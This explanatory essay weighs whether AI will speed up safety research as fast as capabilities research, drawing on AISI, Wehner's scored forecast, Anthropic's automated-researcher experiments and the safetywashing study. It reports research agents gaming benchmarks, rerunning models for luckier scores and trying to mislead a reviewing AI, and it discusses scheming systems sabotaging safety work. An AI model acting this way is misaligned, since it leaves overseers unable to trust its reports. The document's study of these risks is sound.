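In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) examine the safety work that has no good score. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. They argue that even if the agents do not deliberately sabotage anything, the plan could end with people confidently deploying a dangerous system.

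The plan has to produce an estimate of how likely the next model is to be covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers cannot measure this directly, since they would have to put the model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it did. They rely instead on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal about the real model. Experts can all be wrong about this in the same direction, so their agreement does not guarantee that they are right. Capabilities researchers can usually check their progress more easily, because they can measure a model's performance on a benchmark that is fairly close to what they want, change the training and measure again.

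Combining results is another source of error. Suppose ten studies look for a hidden goal, and each has a 50% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that prevents any of them from finding the goal. The chance that they all miss it is then about 10%. Someone who treats the studies as independent will underestimate this chance by a factor of about a hundred, even if every study reports its result correctly.

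People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that reviewers will find them harder to spot in work by AI. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model can tell that it is being tested. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and they produce so much work that people have little time to review each piece.

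Other sciences recover from errors like these because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and correcting the mistake took decades but put no one in danger. An overconfident safety assessment, however, may lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the flaw. For the same reason, AI labour that people cannot trust is a bigger problem for safety research than for capabilities research. If an AI deliberately does bad safety work, the result can still be a convincing assurance that a model is safe, whereas sabotaged capabilities work tends to produce a visibly worse model.

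Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss errors in safety research done by people and by AI, so the size of the problem is unknown. To help measure it, they suggest an experiment in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with its own agents, tries to find them.

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Abram Demski had described a similar danger in terms of "slop", AI output that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Wentworth, whom Demski quotes in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, imagines a company that asks an early, powerful AI system how to align superintelligence. The system gives a plausible answer that does not work. The alignment team cannot test it without building a superintelligence, so the company believes the problem is solved and goes ahead.

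Demski reported something similar in early 2025 after using AI for mathematics. As the models improved, their false proofs became more convincing, and it took longer to find the errors. In mathematics, a researcher can ask for a version of the proof that a computer can check, but nobody can do this for a safety case. A person can check any flaw an AI reviewer points out in a safety case, but if the reviewer finds none, the person still does not know whether the argument is sound.

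A commenter asked why such a system would be any better at capabilities research, arguing that if its safety ideas only sound good, its ideas for improving itself should also fail. Demski replied that people can quickly test whether a proposed improvement works in the short run and discard the ones that don't, but that long-run effects are much harder to check. He therefore preferred to distinguish short-term from long-term effects rather than capabilities from safety.

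Demski's distinction fits the Anthropic experiments well. Safety researchers get excellent feedback on a jailbreak fix they can test in an afternoon. Feedback can also be poor in capabilities research, for example on whether a new architecture will still be worth using in three years. Safety is at a disadvantage to the extent that its important questions are more often about how future, more capable systems will behave.

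### Whether companies will solve the problem anyway

Bad feedback also holds back capabilities research, which Carlsmith gives as a reason for optimism. Models already cheat on the kinds of coding task that matter most for that research, and an assistant that flatters the people planning it could lead to a failed training run. Companies also want AI to design products, plan business strategies and find cures for cancer, and much of this work is hard to judge. They therefore have strong financial reasons to find better ways of evaluating AI output, and safety researchers could use the same methods. The post *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* similarly argues that safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields.

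Such methods include breaking a hard question into smaller ones, having AI systems argue both sides, and training a model to imitate careful human judgements. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these are enough for an overall safety assessment. Experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, and current methods do not handle evidence whose errors are linked, as in the example of the ten studies.

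Carlsmith himself thinks companies' incentives offer only limited reassurance. If a capabilities project fails because of a bad evaluation, the company loses time and money and tries again, but a mistake in a safety case could be irreversible. A company might also automate capabilities research first and turn to biology much later, so the methods that biology needs would arrive after most of the time for safety research had passed. Or companies might avoid the evaluation problem by training models on tasks with clear scores until their general abilities are good enough for everything else. Then the only systems competent to help with hard-to-check safety work might be ones powerful enough to be dangerous, so little of that work would be finished before such systems existed.

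At first, people only need to recognise research that matches the work of the best human experts, not judge superhuman research. Researchers already do this with their colleagues all the time. Carlsmith sees two difficulties even here. A researcher usually has good reason to think a colleague is trying to get things right, but less reason to think so of an AI system. Alignment researchers also disagree about which of their colleagues' work is any good.

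Automated empirical research could help with this too. Agents could run many experiments on debate and other ways of checking answers, using questions whose answers the researchers already know. They could also train a model on easy and medium physics problems and test whether it stays reliable on hard ones, which would indicate how far to trust it on problems nobody can check. If this works, progress on the easily checked part of safety research will speed up the rest, and a general boost in research productivity will help safety more than assessing each part separately would suggest.

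### Giving more safety problems a score

The other way to improve feedback is to turn more safety problems into scored tasks. frmsaul (2026) proposes a large benchmark for this purpose in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 22 November, and notes that several benchmarks test whether AI can do capabilities research and that companies sell training tasks for it. Safety research has only small benchmarks of particular skills, such as AuditBench, which tests methods for auditing a model's alignment. Two small companies specialise in safety research tasks.

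The new benchmark would include tasks such as finding what is wrong with a model that another team has altered, making a model resist jailbreaks, and improving a small model's behaviour through further training. It would show safety researchers which tasks they can hand over to which models, and whether a new model is unexpectedly bad at safety research. frmsaul also hopes that the leading companies would compete for the top score by buying or building more safety research tasks to train on, and that models would then improve at safety research as they have at capabilities research.

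Such a competition could also make models better at capabilities research, since the skills overlap. frmsaul acknowledges this but thinks the effect would be small, because so much money and talent already go into capabilities.

frmsaul doubts that anyone can easily benchmark some kinds of resistance to attack, or whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. People would still have to develop theories of what could go wrong, design new measures and interpret surprising results. The hope is that they would have more time for this once agents did the rest.

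The main danger is that agents will optimise a poor score. The calculation at the start of this section assumes that the correlation between score and real value stays the same, so more attempts always help a little. Real agents can weaken that correlation by finding ways to score well without solving the problem. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents that worked on a single benchmark found methods that did not carry over to others, and general gains came only when agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. A hidden test gives some protection, but Wen and colleagues found that some tricks in mathematics and coding also raised the score on harder problems that the agents had not trained on, because both sets had the same quirks.

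*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) introduces HackBench, a test of how well research agents can locate such tricks, and finds that current agents are not good enough at it. The paper also finds that when people and agents create benchmarks together, people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually design the measures as well as optimise them. A flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that used it.

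For now, much of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. Africa calls this formalisation, and gives the example of defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to automate nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within a year, but thought most of the research programmes under discussion were stuck on formalisation. An AI system can suggest twenty definitions, but a person still has to recognise which one captures the concern. Africa guessed that such help would make formalisation about twice as productive, and that there would be no larger change for at least 18 months.

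Formalisation needs almost no experiment compute, so its labour share is close to 1, and using AI to double effective labour would roughly double its output. If AI also halves the time before a dangerous capability arrives, researchers will finish about as much formalisation as they would have without AI, but far more of the work that already has a score.

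## A scored comparison of ten research areas

Much of safety research gets poor feedback, which makes AI less useful for it, but safety research also needs less compute, which increases the value of AI labour. Jan Wehner (2026) weighs these and five other factors in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, which forecasts the order in which AI will speed up ten areas of machine learning research tenfold.

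A tenfold speedup means that an area makes ten years of progress, at today's pace, in a single year. This does not require full automation. Wehner expects most capabilities areas to reach the tenfold speedup before most safety areas, but gives no dates. Wehner uses a hypothetical example to show why the order matters. If AI made capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but did not greatly speed up alignment research until 2032, capabilities researchers would make about twenty years of progress in those two years, and alignment researchers perhaps only a few.

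### How Wehner made the scores

Wehner gave each area a score from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors, where a higher score means that AI can speed up the area more easily. An area that needs little compute therefore gets a high compute score. The total is a weighted average:

total = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights.

The scores come from about a week's work. Wehner skimmed papers from each area and read AI-written reports on what its researchers do day to day, then scored the area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated the areas. Wehner's judgement counts for five eighths of each final score and the models' ratings for three eighths. The two decimal places come from this averaging and do not mean the scores are precise.

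| Area | Kind | What researchers work on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | Software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | Making models cheaper to train and run | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | Producing and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | Improving a model after its first stage of training | 6.21 |
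| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | Preventing harm even if a model has bad aims | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | Working out what goes on inside a model | 5.53 |
| Pre-training | Capabilities | Better algorithms for the first stage of training | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | Supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check | 4.76 |
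| Alignment theory | Safety | Concepts and mathematics for aligning advanced AI | 4.04 |
| **Capabilities average** | | | **6.45** |
| **Safety average** | | | **5.21** |

Pre-training is the only capabilities area that scores below any safety area. It has good feedback, but its experiments need so much compute that extra labour helps less. Dangerous-capability evaluations score highest of the safety areas, mainly because they involve a lot of engineering and short tasks. Their feedback score is only 3.62, slightly below interpretability's.

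### How much depends on the weights

Wehner warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. We can use the scores to check how sensitive it is. The last column of the table below gives each factor's weight multiplied by the gap between the two averages, so a positive number favours capabilities.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.05 |
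| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +3.23 |
| Data for training AI on the work | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.71 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +10.18 |
| Little need for compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −9.06 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +2.96 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +2.59 |

The gaps total 10.66 points and the weights total 8.6, so the capabilities lead is 10.66 / 8.6, or 1.24. Feedback adds almost as much as the net lead, and compute subtracts nearly the same amount.

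If feedback had no weight, capabilities' lead would shrink to 0.48 points. The remaining weights add up to 6.1, so the averages would be 6.02 for capabilities and 5.94 for safety, which is practically a tie. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the judgement that safety results are much harder to check.

The compute weight can also change the order. Without the compute factor, capabilities would lead by 19.72 points, and each unit of compute weight reduces that lead by 3.62. The lead disappears at a weight of 19.72 / 3.62, or about 5.4, a little over twice Wehner's weight. Giving all seven factors the same weight widens the gap to 7.02 for capabilities against 4.34 for safety, so Wehner's weights are fairly favourable to safety.

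The compute weight should arguably be higher, because the forecast is about a tenfold speedup. In the simple production function, with the labour shares used earlier (0.8 for safety and 0.3 for capabilities), ten times the output takes about 18 times the labour in safety research and more than 2,000 times in capabilities research. A weighted average does not capture this limit, since it lets good feedback make up for missing compute. But Wehner notes that AI may also help researchers use compute more efficiently, which would weaken the limit.

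The same method scores alignment theory too highly. The field gets 10 out of 10 on compute because it needs no chips, and that accounts for 25 of its 34.8 weighted points. But needing no chips helps little when theorists cannot tell whether an AI system's theory is right.

The averages also count every area equally. If pre-training made up half of capabilities research, the capabilities average would fall from 6.45 to 6.04, still well above safety's 5.21. For someone who thinks safety depends mostly on alignment theory, the relevant safety score is 4.04.

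### Objections and omissions

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, expects feedback on capabilities to get worse as models improve. If a model can already do most week-long tasks, testing whether a new version is better may require even longer ones. Researchers then have to speed up these tests or find a quicker substitute. Shah excludes pre-training, because how well a model predicts text is already a good substitute, and efficiency work, because it holds a model's abilities constant and so doesn't need to measure them.

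That leaves post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding. If their feedback scores fell to the safety average of 3.43, the capabilities lead would halve, from 1.24 to 0.62. Even if all three scores fell to 1, capabilities would still lead by 0.2.

Shah thinks many areas of alignment research could continue to use tasks that take minutes or hours. The most natural test of whether a model is only pretending to behave would be to let it gain enough power to take over and see what it does. Safety researchers could never run that test, so they already rely on substitutes, many of them short. This is a good reason to expect the feedback gap to narrow, but a short test is useful only if its result also holds when the model could take over. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only in long runs.

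Shah also objected to the treatment of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. Wehner gives safety areas scores of 1 or 2 for this factor because a scheming system might sabotage safety research. Shah would consider separately the cases where systems scheme and where they do not. Wehner agreed that a more sophisticated model should do this, and had halved the factor's weight to allow for the uncertainty. Removing the factor reduces the capabilities lead to 0.94 and restoring its full weight raises it to 1.51, so capabilities areas stay ahead either way.

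West, in *All of Ben_West🔸's Comments + Replies*, suggested an eighth factor, which is whether a large quantity of mediocre work is useful. Many mediocre ideas for pre-training probably help no one. But control researchers can use many examples of an attacker hiding a backdoor in code, even if the attacks would fool only amateurs. Wehner agreed and thought the factor would help data generation, AI control and dangerous-capability evaluations, but not enough to change the conclusion.

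Another commenter noted that all five capabilities areas belong to the current way of building language models. The list omits work that depended more on insight, such as the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's models. Wehner replied that the forecast would become much less relevant if AGI came from a different approach. Adding a sixth area for insight-driven work would probably lower the capabilities average.

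Wehner names four things the method leaves out: how easily people or agents can work in parallel, where the research process has to wait for people, the effects of partial automation, and researchers moving between areas. The first two probably make the forecast too favourable to alignment theory, which may have long serial steps and needs people to judge its results. The last could help safety if engineers whose work AI has taken over switch to safety research, but they could equally move to other capabilities work.

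Partial automation matters most for how much safety work is finished before a dangerous capability arrives. A safety area that becomes five times as fast and then stops improving never reaches Wehner's threshold of a tenfold speedup. But if the time left has only halved, its researchers still finish two and a half times as much work as they would have without AI. Wehner acknowledges that cumulative progress is what matters and that this threshold is arbitrary, but expects roughly the same conclusion for any threshold between 2 and 30. The order in which areas speed up could also matter less than it seems, because a new generation of models might speed up all ten at almost the same time.

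### Comparison with the 2026 experiments

Wehner published the forecast in January 2026, before Anthropic's two experiments with automated alignment researchers. The later experiment, on ten measurable alignment failures, does not fit well into any of the five safety areas. The agents retrained models to stop failures such as flattering users and obeying hidden instructions. This is post-training for safety, but Wehner lists post-training only under capabilities.

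Suppose safety had a sixth area with the same scores as post-training for task length, engineering and feedback, and the safety average for everything else. Its total would be 6.6, the third highest in the table. The safety average would rise from 5.21 to 5.44, so capabilities would still lead by about one point. These scores are a guess, but they show that the omission affects the ranking of individual areas more than the averages.

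The earlier experiment suggests that the feedback score of 3.88 for scalable oversight may be too low. Wen and colleagues turned one problem in that area into a task with a single score, and agents improved on it quickly. If the whole area had a feedback score of 7.5, the capabilities average, its total would rise from 4.76 to 5.81. But the method tried at production scale gave no clear gain, and Chen and colleagues still class scalable oversight as hard to supervise, so a modest increase in the score seems more reasonable than a large one.

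Both experiments support the high compute scores for safety. Most of the training runs used small models and took from half an hour to two hours. Chen and colleagues also had two teams of 12 agents work for a week each on larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten failures together. Scalable oversight could still need more compute than these experiments suggest, because Wen and colleagues found that some approaches, including reinforcement learning, mostly failed on small models but might work on more capable ones.

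Good ideas from people seem to matter less when agents can easily test many ideas, so the insight and feedback factors are not really independent. Wen and colleagues report that agents succeeded with many approaches the researchers had expected to fail. Agents in the later experiment mostly refined known techniques. Anthropic reports that 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. If researchers found good measures for more safety problems, both gaps would shrink. If neither factor were counted, safety would lead by 6.3 to 5.7.

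Known techniques come from the existing literature, though. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' initial literature review in one run on flattery, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the 0.2 weight for available data may be too low. A higher weight would favour capabilities, which has the larger literature.

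The experiments provide less evidence about scheming. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. However, these agents were trying to get a high score, whereas a scheming system might try to make the research fail, so the low rate of cheating is only a weak reason to raise safety's scores for this factor.

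Companies' incentives also vary within safety research. Anthropic has built another agent system, A3, which takes an example of bad behaviour found by auditing tools and fixes the problem in the model with less human involvement. A company that sells access to a model has commercial reasons to fix visible misbehaviour, so the average incentive score for safety, 3.95, is probably too low for this kind of work. Those reasons hardly apply to alignment theory, which scores 1.88.

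Better scores would require asking researchers about their work. Wehner suggests having them describe a recent day task by task, and tried this in one pilot interview. Concrete questions, such as how much faster a certain tool would make a task, worked better than asking for ratings from 1 to 10, the scale the forecast uses.

### Why cheaper compute changes the ranking

Wehner's totals apply to a boost that adds AI labour. Most of the factors measure how well AI can do the work, and areas score higher on the compute factor if they can use more labour without more chips. If compute gets cheaper instead, the areas that need the most compute gain the most, so a low compute score then indicates a larger gain.

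On the compute scores alone, pre-training would gain most from cheaper compute, followed by data generation, post-training, efficiency work and agent scaffolding. All five capabilities areas rank ahead of every safety area, though agent scaffolding (6.62) only narrowly leads scalable oversight (6.75). Alignment theory would gain least.

Where researchers spend the savings on AI agents instead of larger experiments, Wehner's original ranking applies.

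## Shared tools, faster publication and results that help both sides

A chip can run only one team's experiment at a time, but any number of safety and capabilities teams can use the same free software or read the same paper. How much each side gains from a free tool depends on what that side was using before.

### Who lacked the tool

Anthropic's interpretability team built an internal tool called Garcon for examining and changing what happens inside large models. Neel Nanda left the team to do independent research and found the freely available software frustrating by comparison. Inspired by Garcon, Nanda then wrote TransformerLens, an open-source library that records and edits the internal states of many open language models. Anthropic had little need for the library, but a student with one graphics card could now start an interpretability experiment without first building the tools.

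Suppose a small safety group spends 40% of its time building and repairing software, while researchers at a large company spend only 10% because a specialist team does most of this for them. If a new tool cuts both figures by three quarters, the small group can do the same work in 70% of the time, which makes it 1.43 times as fast. The company's researchers become 1.08 times as fast, or no faster if their software was already as good as the new tool.

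Evaluation software follows a similar pattern. METR used to maintain Vivaria, its own platform for testing AI agents, but later moved to Inspect, AISI's free framework, so it no longer has to develop a whole platform alone. But evaluation tools can also help capabilities research. An Inspect evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which a company can turn into practice tasks for reinforcement learning. This adds little where companies already produce thousands of practice tasks, but it could add more if the tasks train a skill that companies have neglected.

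Software for running models has a wider mix of users. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, uses a chip's memory more efficiently. Its developers reported that it could handle two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems without slower replies. Amazon has used it for its shopping assistant Rufus, and evaluators can use it through Inspect to test open models. The largest developers probably gain less, since they employ engineers to write such software for their own models and chips.

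Leading AI companies use some open tools directly. In 2020, OpenAI standardised on PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training neural networks. If a new version makes large training runs 10% cheaper, a company that spends billions on training saves far more than a group that studies finished models. An open tool therefore tends to favour safety when leading capabilities teams already have an equivalent, and capabilities when it makes large-scale training cheaper.

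Coding agents may make shared tools less important, because a small group can now have an agent write much of its infrastructure. A widely used library still has an advantage, since many people have already found and fixed errors in it. Without that checking, researchers can mistake an error in a homemade interpretability tool for a discovery about the model.

### What companies publish and what they keep

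Leading companies have become secretive about how they build their models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training compute. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had started to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard led by Stanford researchers, developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index covers facts such as what data a company used, so it measures research secrecy only indirectly. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October 2026 assessment are more direct evidence.

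Some companies that release open models still publish capabilities findings. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had used reinforcement learning to train its R1 model to reason through problems, and other developers could build on the description.

The leading companies are more open about safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour, and both published the results. Anthropic's 2026 studies of automated alignment researchers explained the agents' methods and how the agents had cheated. But safety work is not always fully open. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published results from three new benchmarks in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, but gave access to their main dataset only on request.

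These examples suggest that safety researchers depend more on published work than capabilities researchers at the frontier do, which affects who gains when publication gets faster. The examples do not show what share of their safety research the companies publish, because outsiders cannot see the findings that stay internal.

Suppose a round of research takes a year, and other groups learn the result six months later. If every round builds on another group's findings, removing the delay shortens each round from 18 months to 12, and the field moves 1.5 times as fast. A company that builds on its own findings in four rounds out of five waits only in the fifth, so its average round shortens from 13.2 months to 12 and it moves 1.1 times as fast. If the first case describes safety research and the second describes frontier capabilities research, about 36% more safety work is finished by the time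 capabilities reach a given level. The real gain would be smaller, because preprints have already removed much of the delay.

Greater openness about capabilities would reduce the effort that rival companies spend rediscovering what their competitors already know. If this rediscovery takes up half of their research, sharing everything could make each company up to twice as fast. Safety researchers would also learn something useful, but they have less duplication to remove because they already share much of their work.

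### Why a small field gains from publishing

Capabilities researchers read safety papers too, so some safety researchers have wondered whether to publish less. A common argument against this rests on the relative sizes of the two fields. Suppose ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety. Even if all the safety researchers switched to capabilities and were just as good at it, they would add only 10% to capabilities research. But if not publishing made safety researchers half as fast, safety research would lose half its output.

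The 50% slowdown is only an assumption, and the result depends on it. Let d be the share of safety output that would be lost without publication. Let q be the number of years of capabilities work that one year of published safety work replaces, on average. Publishing multiplies safety output by 1/(1 − d) and speeds up capabilities research by a factor of 1 + q/10. If the deadline moves in proportion to capabilities research, the two effects are equal when

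q = 10 × d / (1 − d).

| Safety output lost without publication (d) | Break-even value of q |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 2% | 0.2 |

In the first three rows, publishing does harm only if an average year of safety research helps capabilities more than a year of research aimed at capabilities. This is hard to believe, so the argument for publishing holds even if secrecy slows safety research by only a tenth. If secrecy slows it by only 2%, publishing does harm once a year of safety work replaces more than about ten weeks of capabilities work. A slowdown this small is plausible when only a few people need a result and can share it privately, or when few others use a group's methods. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, an older project proposal, makes a similar allowance for MIRI, which kept some of its research secret and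 worked outside mainstream machine learning.

The same reasoning can be applied to a single paper, which addresses the general objection that such calculations ignore what people know about particular results. Safety papers differ a great deal, so the average is a poor guide to an unusual one. If a paper saves capabilities researchers 100 researcher-years in total, it brings the deadline forward by however long the whole capabilities field takes to do that much work. A safety field a tenth as large would have done ten researcher-years of work in that time, so the paper favours safety only if it saves safety researchers more than ten. Most safety papers probably save capabilities researchers very little, but one that transforms capabilities research could prevent more safety work than hundreds of ordinary papers contribute.

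### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual example of such a paper is the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People repeatedly choose the better of two answers from a model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then strengthens the behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can easily recognise but would find hard to define in code. The safety motive was to give AI systems goals that nobody knows how to write down.

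RLHF also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. Critics argue that RLHF turned an odd text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted, and that the product's success attracted money and talent to capabilities research.

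Christiano responded in 2023 that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue. He said that imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that simpler tricks could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more important over time, but also thought it increasingly certain that somebody else would have developed it. He thought people should generally expect safety research to contribute only a small part of total capabilities progress. He also argued that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later.

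*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes this defence and calls it dangerous to assume that work does little harm because others would soon do the same work. It objects that markets do not find every good idea automatically, and come close only when competition is heavy and people with the relevant information try to use it.

OpenAI's 2022 comparison does not show who is right about imitation learning. The smaller model was trained on examples of good answers as well as with RLHF, and the original GPT-3 had neither kind of training, so the difference between them combines both effects.

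The other part of the dispute is how much later RLHF would have arrived without the safety researchers. Suppose a discovery makes capabilities research 5% faster. If others would have made it two years later, it brings the deadline forward by 5% of two years, or about five weeks. If they would have made it six months later, it does so by nine days. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* reports that its author avoided several ambitious capabilities projects and saw someone else do each of them soon afterwards. But the author also thought nobody had studied the question systematically, and warned that safety researchers have a motive to believe their work does no harm.

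AI companies compete much more heavily now than in 2017, so someone will probably try an obvious idea sooner. Christiano's defence is therefore more convincing for a similar technique published today than for RLHF itself. It is less convincing about investment, because the first popular product to use a technique can change how much money the whole industry receives, even though the technique itself may be easy to replace. Nobody knows how much later another company would have released a chatbot with the same impact.

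Researchers may take longer to find less obvious ideas. Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, disputes the assumption that capabilities researchers have already thought of anything a safety researcher might publish about their field. Some questions have so many parts, and so many links to other fields, that even full-time experts leave promising lines of thought unexplored. Cameron D. gives the example of two psychologists who changed economics by developing prospect theory, a new account of how people make risky choices. Such cases show that outsiders can make important contributions to a well-studied field, but not how often they do. Cameron D. is unsure whether the argument should change what safety researchers do.

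Interpretability research has also contributed to capabilities work. Anthropic researchers studied "induction heads", parts of a model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. In 2022 a team based mainly at Stanford used a task built on this finding to design H3, an alternative to the transformer. H3 did not replace the transformer, so this spillover was much smaller than the one from RLHF.

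### Safety scores that rise with capability

Spillovers in the other direction can make safety research look more productive than it is. If a more capable model automatically does better on a safety benchmark, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and measures how far common benchmarks allow it.

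Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, so it serves as a rough measure of general capability. They then ranked the models by this measure and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. For the 21 models whose training compute they could estimate, they also calculated the correlation between the models' rankings by compute and their rankings on each safety benchmark.

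Two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences, which many researchers used as measures of alignment, turned out to track capability closely.

| Benchmark | How it scores a model | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model grades its answers in 80 conversations | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users choose between the answers of two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

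For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low. By this standard, the two alignment benchmarks measure capability about as well as an ordinary capabilities test. This is unsurprising, since people prefer correct answers. It also fits the history of RLHF, which trains models on the same kind of preference.

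The results are imprecise because they cover only 26 models. With a sample that small, a correlation of 62% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024. Such a wide range tends to raise correlations, because the weakest models do badly on almost everything. The correlation might be weaker among frontier models alone.

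A high correlation with capability means that much of the improvement in a property would have happened anyway. It does not mean that the property is unimportant, or that work on it speeds up capabilities research. The correlation matters when measuring how much safety work is finished before AI reaches a given level of capability. If a score depends mainly on capability, it will be about the same at that level whether AI gets there in five years or ten, so a general boost to research productivity hardly changes it. The useful measure is the improvement beyond what capability alone would predict. For example, if a new model scores 70 and the trend among models of similar ability predicts 66, safety work accounts for at most four points.

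A low correlation doesn't guarantee a good benchmark either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, and a test of something irrelevant would also have a low correlation. Some safety properties may also get worse as models improve. A more capable model usually knows more that could help someone build a weapon, so a score for lacking such knowledge would tend to fall. In such cases, general progress adds to researchers' safety work.

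Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A later Anthropic experiment on ten alignment failures required automated researchers to improve a fixed model, so they could not get a better score by moving to a larger one. This separates a safety gain from a capabilities gain more cleanly than comparing different companies' models does.

The boundary matters for proposals to slow AI development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, which requires a rule for what counts. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they prefer to exempt some activities, including narrow safety work, so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety. In doubtful cases, they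 would rather wrongly count a harmless activity than miss one that speeds up AI, because companies would have a motive to relabel capabilities work as safety.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a limit on compute, but it would miss an idea that takes little compute to develop and later makes large training runs more valuable. The 2017 experiments with simulated robots, for example, needed very little compute by today's standards.

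### The dispute over conceptual reasoning

Since 2026, safety researchers have been arguing about whether to deliberately improve AI systems' conceptual reasoning. Conceptual research depends on this skill, and AI systems are still weaker at it than at tasks with clear scores. If researchers could improve it without improving much else, alignment research would speed up more than capabilities research.

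Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and others at Redwood Research are trying to do this, partly in collaboration with Anthropic. They expect that once AI systems can reduce AI risks as well as human experts can, the systems' output may dwarf unassisted human work. It then matters a great deal whether this happens before or after dangerous capabilities arrive. Their Conceptual Reasoning Index is meant to make progress measurable, and combines three tests:

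| Test | What a model has to do | Size of the scored set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Judge arguments against a position, as human experts did | 1,461 arguments | 60% |
| ACCoRD | Give logically consistent probabilities and preferences | 567 checked constraints | 20% |
| DTBench | Reason about decisions that involve predictions or copies of itself | 407 questions | 20% |

An ACCoRD constraint might check that a model never assigns "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. On the overall scale, guessing scores 0 and the highest realistic score is about 91, because human ratings are noisy. As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments in LMCA, which is a weakness of the index. Other experts agreed with each other fairly well on the arguments that several people rated, but a model could still score highly partly by learning one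 group's taste.

Critics object that poor judgement of messy arguments also holds back capabilities research, because it makes AI systems bad at choosing research directions or inventing new training methods. Better conceptual reasoning would then bring dangerous systems forward and leave less time for everything else, including political work that AI cannot speed up much. Their favourite example is the instruction "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get better answers from existing models. It worked on many kinds of problem and helped inspire the training of today's reasoning models.

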